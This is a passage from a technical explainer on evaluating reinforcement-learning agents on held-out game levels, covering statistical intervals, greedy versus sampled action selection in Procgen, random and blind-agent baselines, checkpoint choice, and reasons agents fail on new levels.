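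Redrawing levels for each run works less well when levels are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning for High-Level Strategic Control in Tower Defense Games* (2024) drew a new subset from 40 levels for each of five runs. The largest subsets had 20 levels, so any two would share about ten on average. Because of this overlap, the spread between runs probably understates how much the choice of levels matters.

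Three or five runs may also be too few to reveal how often training fails. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and another algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. The distribution of results was often lopsided or had two separate peaks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed. At that rate, three runs would include no failures about a third of the time. Tanaka and Mahmood measured returns during training, so their figures may not carry over to held-out levels. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, because the standard error of the mean shrinks as runs are added, even if individual runs vary just as much.

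Separating the sources of variation also helps narrow down why the Mario killer did worse with 50,000 training levels than with 10,000. With 1,000 test levels, the standard error of that difference is at most about 2 points if the levels are independent, so the choice of test levels can't explain a 14-point drop. Training sets this large should also vary little from one draw to the next, but an unlucky training run is harder to rule out.

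### Intervals around the score

Researchers often express the uncertainty as a bootstrap interval. They draw L levels at random from the L tested, allowing repeats, and compute the mean score. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the means. Each draw must take a whole level with all its episodes, because drawing individual episodes would treat 1,000 attempts at one level as if they were 1,000 levels.

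The method fails when there are few levels. With one level, every draw is the same level, so the interval reflects at most the random variation between episodes. Qiu found the same problem with the programming tasks. The nominal 95 per cent intervals from resampling repositories contained the true score 53 per cent of the time when the 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when all 40 came from one.

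If an agent passes all eight levels, the bootstrap and the usual formula based on the normal distribution both give an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, which is absurd. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on that formula with fewer than a few hundred items. With only eight levels, it is better to calculate directly from the probability of a run of passes, as in the 29-level example.

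Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, made bootstrap intervals popular in reinforcement learning. Their version resamples training runs within each game but keeps the games fixed, so the interval describes how the result might change with new runs on the same games. When they resampled the games as well, the intervals became much wider. By the same reasoning, a claim about new levels needs an interval that resamples levels.

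They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This stops one extreme score from dominating, but it distorts the pass rate when applied to passes and failures on individual levels. If an agent passes 67 per cent of levels, the bottom quarter is all failures and the top quarter is all passes, so dropping both raises its score to 84 per cent. Any agent that passes at least 75 per cent gets a perfect score. The researcher should average over levels first, and use the interquartile mean only to combine those averages across runs or games.

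An alternative is to model the levels explicitly. Arimura and colleagues fitted a logistic model in which the log-odds of winning depend on the number of training levels and the type of agent, plus a random effect for each test level and each training run. The random effects account for levels that are hard for every agent and runs that do badly on every level. With only one test level, such a model could not separate the level's difficulty from the agent's skill. Each tenfold increase in training levels multiplied the odds of winning by 3.70 for the runner, 2.83 for the killer and 4.34 for the collector. These figures assume that every tenfold increase has the same effect, which the killer's later drop contradicts, so they also fitted a model with a separate effect for each training set size.

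To compare two agents, the researcher should test both on the same levels and analyse the difference in their scores on each level. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across levels, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if each agent were tested on its own independently drawn levels. Using different test levels can change the result of the comparison, as Keshari found when redrawing them in Procgen.

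### One deliberately chosen level

One level is enough to refute the claim that an agent can play any level of a game, provided that the agent reliably fails it and a competent player can finish it. The same level doesn't refute the claim that the agent solves 98 per cent of levels, because such an agent still fails one level in 50, and a determined search will find one.

A chosen level can also help to diagnose a weakness. Suppose an agent playing a version of Frogger fails a level with a river along the starting row. The researcher can make a copy of the level without the river and let the agent play both many times. If the agent succeeds only when the river is gone, the river was the obstacle on that level. The extra episodes are useful here because the claim concerns only this level and the main uncertainty is chance variation between episodes. Testing whether rivers cause trouble elsewhere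 requires more levels.

A level chosen for its low score may look hard only because the agent was unlucky there. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) simulated four episodes on each of 2,000 levels, all with a true success rate of 50 per cent. The worst quarter of the levels appeared to have a success rate of 19 per cent. When separate episodes were used to pick the worst levels and to score them, the figure was 49 per cent, so the low scores were almost entirely due to bad luck. *No Regrets* (2024) guards against this by running the agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels, picking out the levels where it does worst, and scoring it on those again with new episodes.

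## Scoring the agent: chance level, action selection and checkpoint

A policy gives each action a probability. Researchers commonly either draw each action at random according to those probabilities (sampled selection) or always take the most probable one (greedy selection). The choice can reverse the result of a held-out level test. Keshari trained agents on Miner, a Procgen game about digging for diamonds. On held-out levels, an agent that pressed buttons at random averaged 1.17 points. The same trained agents averaged 5.93 with sampled actions, about five times as much, and 0.60 with greedy actions, about half as much.

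### A random floor on the same levels

Keshari used eight of the 16 Procgen games on the easy setting, with 200 training levels and 100 held-out levels for each game. The agents trained with PPO for 8 million steps, about a third of what Procgen's designers recommend for that setting. Half used the IMPALA network, and half used a variant that combines features from several scales of the image. Each network had three training runs per game, which made 48 agents in all.

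Every agent played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on the held-out levels under each action-selection rule. To measure the chance level, Keshari ran a player that chose uniformly among Procgen's 15 actions, using the same test code and selection of levels. Easier levels or a different way of counting episodes therefore can't explain a difference in score between this player and an agent. This measurement takes minutes because it requires no training.

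These are the mean returns on held-out levels:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, all six agents beat the floor with sampled actions and all six fell below it with greedy ones. Heist pays 10 points or nothing, so its scores convert directly into success rates. The agents finished about 29 per cent of new levels when sampling and 5 per cent when greedy, and random play finished 32 per cent. Someone who saw only the two trained scores might think that sampling inflates the result sixfold. The floor suggests a different reading, in which greedy selection does worse than chance and sampling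 does about as well as chance. (The difference between 29 and 32 per cent is within the noise, though the data are also too noisy to show that the two are equal.)

On FruitBot, by contrast, all six agents score higher with greedy actions than with sampled ones, so no single correction factor could convert sampled scores into greedy scores.

### Why greedy play can do worse than chance

Keshari suggests that greedy selection does badly when a policy gives its top actions similar probabilities. If one action has a probability of 30 per cent and another 29 per cent, a greedy agent takes the first every time, even if the difference is arbitrary. It may repeat a failing move until the episode ends, whereas a random player would eventually try another.

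Procgen makes this kind of trap likely. The games are deterministic and the standard agent has no memory, so a greedy agent that returns to the same spot in a maze, with nothing else changed, will make the same move again and loop forever. FruitBot scrolls forward automatically, so an agent can't stay stuck in one place, and greedy play did better in that game. This fits the explanation, although the eight games differ in many other ways.

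The same problem arises in automated planning. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) notes that random noise in the choice of actions helps a policy avoid cycles but "blurs the results". It therefore tests its greedy policy both unchanged and with a rule against revisiting any state. The same comparison in Miner or Heist would test Keshari's explanation more directly, because greedy scores should recover under that rule if loops are the cause.

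Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, three different actions all move the player left. Suppose a policy gives each of them a probability of 20 per cent and gives "up" 25 per cent. With sampled selection the agent goes left 60 per cent of the time, but with greedy selection it goes up.

Keshari checked this by grouping the actions with identical effects, adding up the probabilities in each group, and choosing from the most probable group. This changed the kind of move on 38 per cent of held-out steps in Miner and 73 per cent in Heist, but scores fell from 0.60 to 0.47 in Miner and from 0.45 to 0.08 in Heist. Grouping did not do significantly better than ordinary greedy selection in any of the eight games.

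Duplicate actions therefore don't seem to be the main problem, but this doesn't establish that loops are. Keshari grouped only actions that had the same effect in all 400 situations taken from random play, which misses actions that are equivalent only in some situations. The groups may also have combined actions that a trained agent needs to distinguish. In StarPilot, where sampled and greedy play score about the same, grouping lowered the average from 17.89 to 14.70, though with six agents that drop could be due to chance.

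Randomness doesn't always help. *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House* (2019) tested agents on unseen text adventure games. Sampling from the policy worked much better than greedy play, but greedy play with 5 per cent of actions replaced by completely random ones did worse, because a single dangerous action can end the game. Sampling rarely picks an action that the policy rates as very bad.

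The two rules should usually pick the same action when the policy strongly prefers one action on most screens. Researchers measure the strength of this preference with entropy, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. In Keshari's agents, entropy was 66 per cent of the maximum in StarPilot and 95 per cent in Heist. But entropy is a poor guide to whether an agent has learned anything, because an agent may spread probability over actions with identical effects. This accounted for about two thirds of the entropy of the agents in Miner, which was 77 per cent of the maximum.

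### Reading the gap against the floor

The action-selection rule also changes the generalisation gap. In Heist, Keshari's agents averaged 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on held-out levels with sampled actions, a gap of 1.54. With greedy actions they averaged 1.16 and 0.45, a gap of 0.71. Both greedy scores are far below chance, so the smaller gap is not evidence of better generalisation.

In Heist, even the random player averaged higher on the training levels (3.54) than on the held-out ones (3.15). Sampling error could easily explain this gap of 0.39. But if the training levels really were that much easier, about a quarter of the sampled agents' gap would come from level difficulty rather than training. This is a good reason to measure chance level on both sets of levels.

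Keshari also trained new agents for 25 million steps on three of the games. In Heist, their sampled return was 6.94 on training levels, well above the floor of 3.54, but 3.00 on held-out levels, no better than random play. The agents had clearly learned to finish many of the training levels, but that success did not measurably carry over to the held-out ones. Training time may not be the only reason these agents differed from the earlier ones, because the longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, and so made about 381 policy updates instead of 1,953.

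Comparing returns with the floor can also weaken the case that one method generalises better than another. In these longer Heist runs, the sampled gap was 4.47 for the IMPALA network and 3.41 for the variant, a statistically clear difference in the variant's favour. But held-out returns were about 2.67 for the IMPALA network and 3.34 for the variant, on either side of the floor of 3.15. Keshari calls the gap difference "a real measurement and weak evidence about generalization".

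### Drawing the test levels again

Procgen picks a different selection of held-out levels each time the test runs, unless the researcher fixes a seed. Keshari tested the longer-trained Heist agents on three selections and compared the two networks' held-out returns on each. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. By the conventional threshold of 0.05, whether one network was significantly better on new levels therefore depended on which levels Procgen picked.

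Testing on more levels reduces this problem, and fixing the seed lets other researchers reproduce the result. Keshari did both by averaging each agent's score over three fixed selections. An agent's three scores don't represent three independent agents, since they all come from the same trained network.

The result also depends on the statistical test. By a simple rule of thumb, greedy play was at or below the floor in three of the eight games. After correcting for the greater chance of a false alarm across eight comparisons, it was significantly below the floor only in Miner and Heist. Keshari wrote down the corrected analysis before the full results were available, but after seeing results from the first selection of levels.

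### Which rule researchers use

Keshari read the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO and similar algorithms. In nine, the line that runs the evaluation doesn't specify how to select actions. Three of those nine use a default setting, and the other six reuse the training code, which samples so that the agent explores. The remaining two are UCB-DrAC, where sampling is set explicitly, and Impoola, which has an option for it.

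This doesn't mean that the published results are wrong, and Keshari doesn't claim that they are. Sampling tests the policy that PPO trained. But a researcher who changes software may also change the action-selection rule without noticing. Stable-Baselines3 is a widely used software library, and its *Evaluation Helper* documentation describes a test function that selects greedy actions by default. The library's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* recommends trying greedy selection with PPO because it "frequently leads to better performance". That may be true of many tasks, but greedy selection would have cut the score of Keshari's Miner agents from 5.93 to 0.60.

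Agents such as DQN estimate how good each action is instead of learning probabilities, so greedy selection is their trained policy. Researchers often add a small chance of a random action, and its size varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* points out that the code for one such method, DrQ, used 5 per cent during tests instead of the standard 0.1 per cent.

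### How far Keshari's results apply

The main limitation is that Keshari's agents were weak. After 8 million steps, their mean normalised return on held-out levels was 0.19, not far above blind play. Training was short, and Keshari's code left out the usual rescaling of rewards. A stronger agent would often give one action a higher probability, and the choice of action-selection rule would then matter less.

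Weak training probably doesn't fully explain the Heist result. The longer-trained agents still did no better than chance on new levels, and by Keshari's reading of the published curves, Cobbe and colleagues' easy-setting agents also ended near 2 points on held-out levels. The study covers only one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, with six agents per game in the main experiment. In BigFish and BossFight, six agents were too few to tell whether they beat the floor, partly because the two networks performed so differently. The results are good evidence that the selection rule can reverse a conclusion, but they don't establish how often this happens with well-trained agents.

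### Stricter references than random play

An agent can beat random play without having learned much. Cobbe and colleagues used a stricter reference to set Procgen's minimum scores: an agent trained on a blank screen. On the easy setting of CoinRun, this minimum is 5, well above the 3.28 from random play, presumably because a blind agent can still learn to keep running and jumping to the right. Keshari's agents scored 5.72 with sampled actions, comfortably above random play but only slightly above the blind agent. In Dodgeball, they scored 1.09, more than twice the random score but below the blind agent's 1.5.

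The published minimums are rounded and come from different levels and different test code. A researcher who wants a close comparison should train a new blind agent and score it on the same held-out levels as the main agent.

A fixed-action baseline needs no training. In Super Mario Bros. the obvious choice is to hold the right button. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (Ponnock and Ho, 2026) uses a simplified copy of the first level and leaves out leftward movement because the goal is always to the right. Its agents get 100 points for reaching the flagpole and half a point for each step to the right, and these steps add up to about 50 points over the level. With a reward like this, an agent that only walks right earns something on any new level until it hits an obstacle or dies. A paper should therefore report the return alongside the share of levels finished and the return from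 holding right. A script that also jumps at regular intervals would be harder to beat.

For the upper end of the scale, a researcher can train a separate specialist directly on the test level. Teoh and colleagues do this when they don't know the best possible result in a test environment, and express the main agent's result as a share of what the specialists achieved. Their formula handles several rewards at once. For a single reward, a similar measure is

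share = (R − floor) / (specialist − floor)

where R is the main agent's return on the held-out level. In the Zelda-like game of Justesen and colleagues, agents trained on levels 0 to 3 scored 1.91 on the withheld level 4, where random play scored 0.18 and specialists scored 5.93. The share is 1.73 / 5.75, or 30 per cent.

It doesn't matter if the specialist memorised the level, since it only serves to show what score is possible. But a specialist's score is not the true maximum, which was 8 in that game. A specialist can also fail completely on a hard level, as PPO did when trained on single Procgen levels with rare rewards. The share is then meaningless, and the researcher needs other evidence that the level is playable, such as a human player's score.

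### Success in at least one of several attempts

Arimura and colleagues counted a Mario level as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of passing such a test with k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out. At a 20 per cent success rate, ten straight failures have probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, which leaves an 89 per cent chance of passing.

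*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) pairs this measure with a stricter one, the probability that every attempt succeeds, which reflects how consistent the agent is. For ten independent attempts the two compare as follows:

| Success on one attempt | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 89% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
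| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

A best-of-ten score can hardly distinguish an agent that fails half the time from one that almost never fails. It also depends on how success is spread over levels, so two agents that both succeed on 20 per cent of single attempts can get different scores. An agent with a 20 per cent chance on every level passes 89 per cent of them, while one that always solves one level in five and never solves the others passes 20 per cent.

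The best Mario agent won 85.5 per cent of its test levels by this measure. If its attempts were independent, its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 18 per cent (if all levels were equally hard for it) to 85.5 per cent (if it always won some levels and never won the rest).

Extra attempts help a random player too. Random play finished 32 per cent of new Heist levels in Keshari's test. If that chance were the same on every level, random play would pass 98 per cent of them under best-of-ten scoring, which counts a level as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. The random baseline therefore needs the same number of attempts as the agent. Best-of-ten scoring also favours agents that sample their actions, because a greedy agent in a deterministic game plays the same way on every attempt.

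Best-of-k scoring can still show whether a policy can ever produce a solution. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* recommends it for finding solutions that an agent reaches only occasionally, but warns that the score does not predict what the agent could do after more training or set an upper bound on it.

### Which version of the agent to test

An agent changes throughout training, so a score should come from a particular checkpoint, which is a copy of the network saved at one moment. Keshari tested the final checkpoint of every run. Six of the eleven codebases that test on held-out levels instead run the test alongside training and report an average over recent episodes. The agents don't learn from those episodes, so the levels remain held out, but the average covers several versions of the policy and may not describe any one of them. Keshari did not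 measure how much difference this makes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* describes an average over the last training episodes as relatively safe for comparing algorithms, but a fixed checkpoint is better for a claim about one agent.

An average taken during training also includes the random actions the agent used to explore. Ponnock and Ho compared four algorithms by how often they won over the last 500 of 10,000 training episodes. By then DQN was taking random actions 5 per cent of the time, and the others 1 per cent. Crossing the level takes about 100 steps to the right, so DQN made roughly five random moves per attempt and the others about one. DQN won 76 per cent of its attempts on the hardest version of the level, and the best of the others won 95 per cent. Some of that difference may come from the extra random moves. Testing the final checkpoints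 without random moves would show how much.

Reporting the best checkpoint instead of the last one can overstate the agent's success rate. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation suggests testing an agent periodically during training, usually for 5 to 20 episodes. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and each plays 20 episodes on new levels. The best of the ten will appear to succeed about 67 per cent of the time on average, purely through luck.

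Reporting an agent's best score from several tests during training has affected published comparisons. The published result for CURL, a method for learning Atari games from little experience, was its highest score from ten such tests. CURL had seemed better than an older method, DER, but when *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* scored DER in the same way, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result. The same bias arises when a researcher trains several agents and reports only the best.

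Sometimes there is a good reason not to use the last checkpoint. Farebrother and colleagues' Freeway agents, for instance, got worse on modes with heavier traffic as training went on. The researcher can use a third set of levels, called validation levels, to choose a checkpoint, and then test it once on the held-out levels. A level generator can produce validation levels from another range of seeds. If there are only a few hand-made levels, setting some aside may leave too few for training and testing, and it is simpler to fix the number of training steps in advance.

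### A reporting checklist

Keshari recommends stating the action rule, fixing the random seeds and statistical tests beforehand, and measuring the floor on both sets of levels. A fuller list for a held-out level test is:

1. Name the checkpoint and how it was chosen, and keep the held-out levels out of that choice.
2. State whether actions were sampled or greedy, and use the same rule on training and held-out levels. For PPO agents, give both scores. For agents like DQN, give the chance of a random action.
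3. Give the seeds or names of the training and held-out levels, the difficulty setting, and the seed that selected the levels for each test.
4. Give the mean return on each set of levels as well as the gap, and the share of levels finished if the reward also pays for partial progress.
5. Give the success rate for a single attempt. If there is also a best-of-k score, state k.
6. Measure random play on both sets of levels, with the same code, time limit and number of attempts.
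7. Add a blind agent or a fixed action as a stricter reference, and a specialist trained on the held-out level if there is enough computing power.
8. Give the number of training runs and the result of each.
9. Choose the statistical tests before seeing the results, and correct for the number of games or levels compared.

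## Reasons for failing a new level other than memorisation

Memorising the training levels is only one reason an agent might do badly on a held-out level. The agent may never have learned the training levels, or the new level may be harder. The artwork may have changed, or the agent may have reached a position it never practised or committed too firmly to a guess. These explanations predict different scores on other levels, so a researcher can usually test for them.

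### The agent never learned its training levels

An agent can fail a new level because it never learned to play its training levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compares several training methods on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels per game. In BossFight, agents trained with a method called LEEP averaged 0.5 points on new levels, while PPO agents averaged 7.4. But the LEEP agents averaged only 0.3 on their training levels, against 8.0 for PPO. Their low scores on new levels are therefore not evidence that they memorised the training levels, nor does their tiny generalisation gap show that they learned to play.

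Partial failure to learn the training levels is easier to miss than complete failure. In Zisselman and colleagues' comparison on Leaper, PPO agents averaged 5.5 on training levels and 4.9 on new ones, while PPG, a related algorithm, averaged 9.3 and 8.5. PPG's scores show that the game can be learned from 200 levels. PPO was already almost four points behind PPG on the training levels, which explains most of its poor result on new ones.

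Researchers can check whether an agent has learned too little by comparing its score on the training levels with the random floor. If the two are close, they should train for longer or change the algorithm before concluding anything about memorisation. Too little learning could explain why Keshari's Heist agents failed on new levels after 8 million steps, since they were not significantly above the floor on training levels either. It couldn't explain the same failure after 25 million steps, when the agents had learned to finish many of their training levels.

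### The new level is harder or needs something new

An agent may fail a held-out level because the pits are wider, or because an enemy flies when all the training enemies walked. The earlier advice was to train a specialist on the level and, if it fails too, not to use the level to detect memorisation. But the specialist needs enough training. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) trained a new PPO agent on each of 20 held-out CoinRun levels for 2 million steps. They also fine-tuned agents that had already trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 other levels, using the same 2 million steps on each held-out level. The fine-tuned agents learned faster and finished with higher scores. A specialist trained from scratch can therefore make a level look harder than it is, and a fine-tuned agent is a better reference when training time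 is short.

Some skills are also hard to learn in isolation. In *Avalon* (2022), a benchmark of generated worlds, tasks such as jumping and climbing were too difficult for agents to learn by training on those tasks alone, but agents could sometimes learn them when they also trained on other tasks. Human scores in *Avalon* were well above those of the best agents. A good score from a human, or from a program that searches ahead in a copy of the game, shows that a level is playable, but not that the training levels contained everything the agent needed.

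A missing mechanic is harder to detect, because a specialist can learn it on the held-out level itself. If the training levels had no flying enemies, for example, the researcher can train a second agent with extra levels that include them but have different layouts from the held-out level. A third agent should get the same number of extra levels without flying enemies, since extra variety alone could raise the score. If only the second agent scores higher than the first on the held-out level, the first failed because it hadn't trained with flying enemies.

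To check whether difficulty explains a failure, it helps to test at several difficulty settings instead of one. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tests agents on held-out tasks across a range of difficulties. If an agent matches its training score on new levels of the same difficulty and does worse only on harder ones, difficulty is the likely cause. An agent that had memorised its training levels would already score much lower on new levels of the same difficulty.

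### The level looks different but plays the same

Zisselman and colleagues point out that Procgen levels differ in appearance (such as the colours of the fish in BigFish or the background in Jumper) and in structure (such as the walls in Maze or the positions of the keys in Heist). A new seed usually changes both, so a low score doesn't show which change caused it.

An agent can fail a new level just because it looks different. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, built a small game on a cross-shaped grid, where the player has to reach the centre. In each of the four training levels, the player starts at a different end of the cross and the background has a different colour. PPO agents learned all four perfectly, then failed on a level with a white background. On the direct routes in training, the colour alone determined the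 correct move, so the agents had no need to use the player's position.

That is memorisation in the sense used here, because a rule such as "on blue, go left" works only on the blue level. But an agent might also fail because its network has never processed a white background and no longer detects the player properly. To separate dependence on the level from trouble with the artwork, the researcher should change the layout and the artwork independently. These are success rates for three invented agents:

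| Agent | Familiar layout and art | Familiar layout, new art | New layout, familiar art | New layout and art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 92% | 35% | 33% |
| B | 95% | 40% | 90% | 38% |
| C | 95% | 40% | 35% | 30% |

The three agents perform similarly on the usual test (last column). Agent B handles new layouts well, so it has learned to play, but only with artwork it knows. Agent A depends on the layouts it trained on. Agent C fails when either the layout or the artwork changes, as we would expect if it recognises each training level by its artwork and recalls what to do there. The test with a new layout and familiar artwork is therefore the most useful for detecting memorisation.

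Procgen has options that replace the backgrounds with plain black, restrict a game to a single art theme, or draw objects as plain coloured shapes. A researcher can therefore train with one theme and test new seeds with the same theme. Testing a familiar layout with new art takes more care, because a generator may use the same stream of random numbers for both, and changing the art could then also move the walls. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two versions of a level before using them.

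Training methods that discourage an agent from relying on appearance give indirect evidence of how much appearance matters. One such method, IDAAC, builds on Raileanu and Fergus's separate policy and value networks. On new levels of BigFish, IDAAC averaged 18.5 and PPO averaged 2.9, while in Maze both averaged 5.6. This fits the idea that appearance matters more in BigFish than in Maze. However, IDAAC also scored higher on BigFish's training levels, with 21.8 to PPO's 8.9. Much of its advantage therefore came from learning the game better during training.

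Making every level look the same doesn't prevent memorisation. Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal in Maze and trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes. It solved 85 per cent of them, but did about as well as a random policy on new mazes. An agent can solve the training mazes by trying to move, noticing where it gets blocked, and working out which maze it is in.

### The agent gets into a situation it never practised

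As an agent improves, it spends most of its time on the routes that work, so it may learn very little about the rest of the level. On a new level, one small mistake can put it in a kind of position it rarely encountered in training, and it may fail to recover.

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this on a 5 by 5 grid. In training, the agent always started in one corner, with the goal in an adjacent corner. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The reward was 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for every other step. The agent learned a table with a separate entry for each move from each square, so the result could not be due to a neural network misclassifying images of the grid.

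The first group of agents explored in the usual way, by making a random move with a fixed probability. They soon played perfectly from the training start, but did badly from the new one, with results that varied widely from run to run. The second group chose the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × √(log t / N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return from move a in square s, t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that move there, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is large for moves the agent has rarely tried. These agents also mastered the training task quickly, and they reliably found the best route from the new start. The two groups were equally good in training and differed only in what they had learned about squares they didn't need.

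Jiang and colleagues then built EDE, a method for larger games that sends the agent towards situations where several value estimates disagree. It is designed to ignore uncertainty about which level the agent is in, since more exploration can't remove that. On Procgen's easy setting, EDE's median score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it extends. This result is weaker evidence about unpractised situations than the grid experiment, because better exploration can also help an agent learn the training levels.

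#### Which situations training can reach

In the grid experiment, the agent could have visited the new starting square during training. Weltevrede and colleagues call such a state reachable, meaning that some policy could encounter it on the training levels. A new level with different walls usually consists of unreachable states, because the agent could never see the same picture on the training levels. It is less obvious why exploring during training should help with unreachable states.

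The proposed explanation is that extra exploration removes misleading patterns from the training data. In the cross-shaped game, an agent that visits every arm of the cross on every training level sees each position against all four background colours. The correct move can then be predicted from the position but not from the colour. Agents trained this way did generalise to the white background. An earlier version of this work, *Explore-Go* (2024), suggests that the extra states may also encourage a network to represent different-looking situations in the same way.

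Exploring more can also make an agent's value estimates less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues found this when they trained a DQN agent on 200 levels of Four Rooms, a grid game with doorways between the rooms. Adding some random moves to the training data slightly raised the agent's score on new levels and hardly changed its training score. But its value estimates got worse, because an agent that wanders into a new place and out again doesn't learn what would have happened if it had carried on playing properly.

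Their remedy, also called Explore-Go, starts each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then plays normally from wherever it ends up, and learns only from that second part. Both DQN and PPO agents did better on new levels with this change. Another DQN variant explored a larger fraction of the possible states but had less accurate value estimates, and it generalised worse. So how accurately the agent learns in unusual states seems to matter as well as how many it visits, although Weltevrede and colleagues say their experiments don't fully isolate the two.

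In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained new networks to copy an existing policy for a simulated robot arm. When the copies learned from the policy's normal play on four training levels, they averaged 0.39 on new levels. When they also learned from play that began in random poses, they averaged 0.49. The training levels were the same, so the improvement came from a greater variety of situations. But the copies still scored 1.14 on the training levels, so most of the gap remained. In a simpler version of the task, increasing the number of training levels from four to eight raised the score on new levels from 0.78 to 1.11, almost as high as in training.

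#### Failing on a familiar level

If unpractised situations are the problem, an agent should also fail on a training level when something pushes it off its usual route. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, tested this in a maze with two goals. A green or purple signal at the start shows which goal is correct, and the agent has to remember the signal. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Once it is on a path, its location shows which goal is correct, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

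Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. They could no longer choose the correct goal, and their returns dropped. The agents could have reached the same positions in the original maze, so the task wasn't new to them. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this problem, called out-of-trajectory generalisation, from adapting to an environment with different rewards, pictures or rules.

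Random starts on the training levels are a similar check, but an agent that has memorised a route will fail it too. Another test is for a human player to take the agent past the point where it gets stuck on the held-out level, then hand back control. The agent should make good progress from there if it can play but had got into an unfamiliar position, whereas it will probably get stuck again soon if it knows only its training levels.

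### The agent commits to an uncertain guess

A policy that is best on every training level can be a poor choice for a new one, even if the agent has learned something useful. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. With enough practice, the robot can read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

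A policy that read every map perfectly would be the best one in every zoo, so the example satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality. But the robot doesn't learn to read every map from a limited number of training zoos.

#### A guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which the agent guesses the label of a picture of clothing. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and guesses again. They trained a DQN agent, which always gives the same answer to the same picture, so on a new picture it is either right immediately or repeats its mistake until the episode ends.

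Two variants performed as well as the original agent in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

The difference can be large. Suppose an agent correctly judges that a picture is 80 per cent likely to be a shirt and 20 per cent likely to be a coat. Each wrong guess loses one point, and an episode lasts at most 20 guesses. If the agent always guesses "shirt", it loses 20 points in one case out of five, or 4 points on average. If it switches to "coat" after a mistake, it loses 0.2 points on average.

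An agent without memory can't tell that it has already guessed "shirt", so it does best by guessing at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of how likely that label is to be correct. Here it should guess "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, for an average loss of about 0.8 points. Choosing actions at random can therefore be the best policy on a new level, even though it would be a mistake on a level the agent knows perfectly.

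#### The epistemic POMDP

The general version of this argument uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent lacks some relevant information. In an ordinary POMDP, part of the game is hidden, such as an opponent's cards. In what Ghosh and colleagues call an epistemic POMDP, the screen may show everything, but the agent doesn't know what it implies because its training levels fit several versions of the game.

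Let D be the agent's experience on the training levels, and P(M | D) the probability, given that experience, that version M is the true one. The expected return of a policy π on new levels is then

Σ P(M | D) × R(π, M)

summed over all the versions, where R(π, M) is the policy's expected return in version M. It is as if the game secretly picked a version at the start of each episode. The best policy for this problem generally needs memory, since what happens early in an episode helps to show which version is the true one. It may also take actions that are not the best choice in any single version, as looking through the windows is for the zookeeper.

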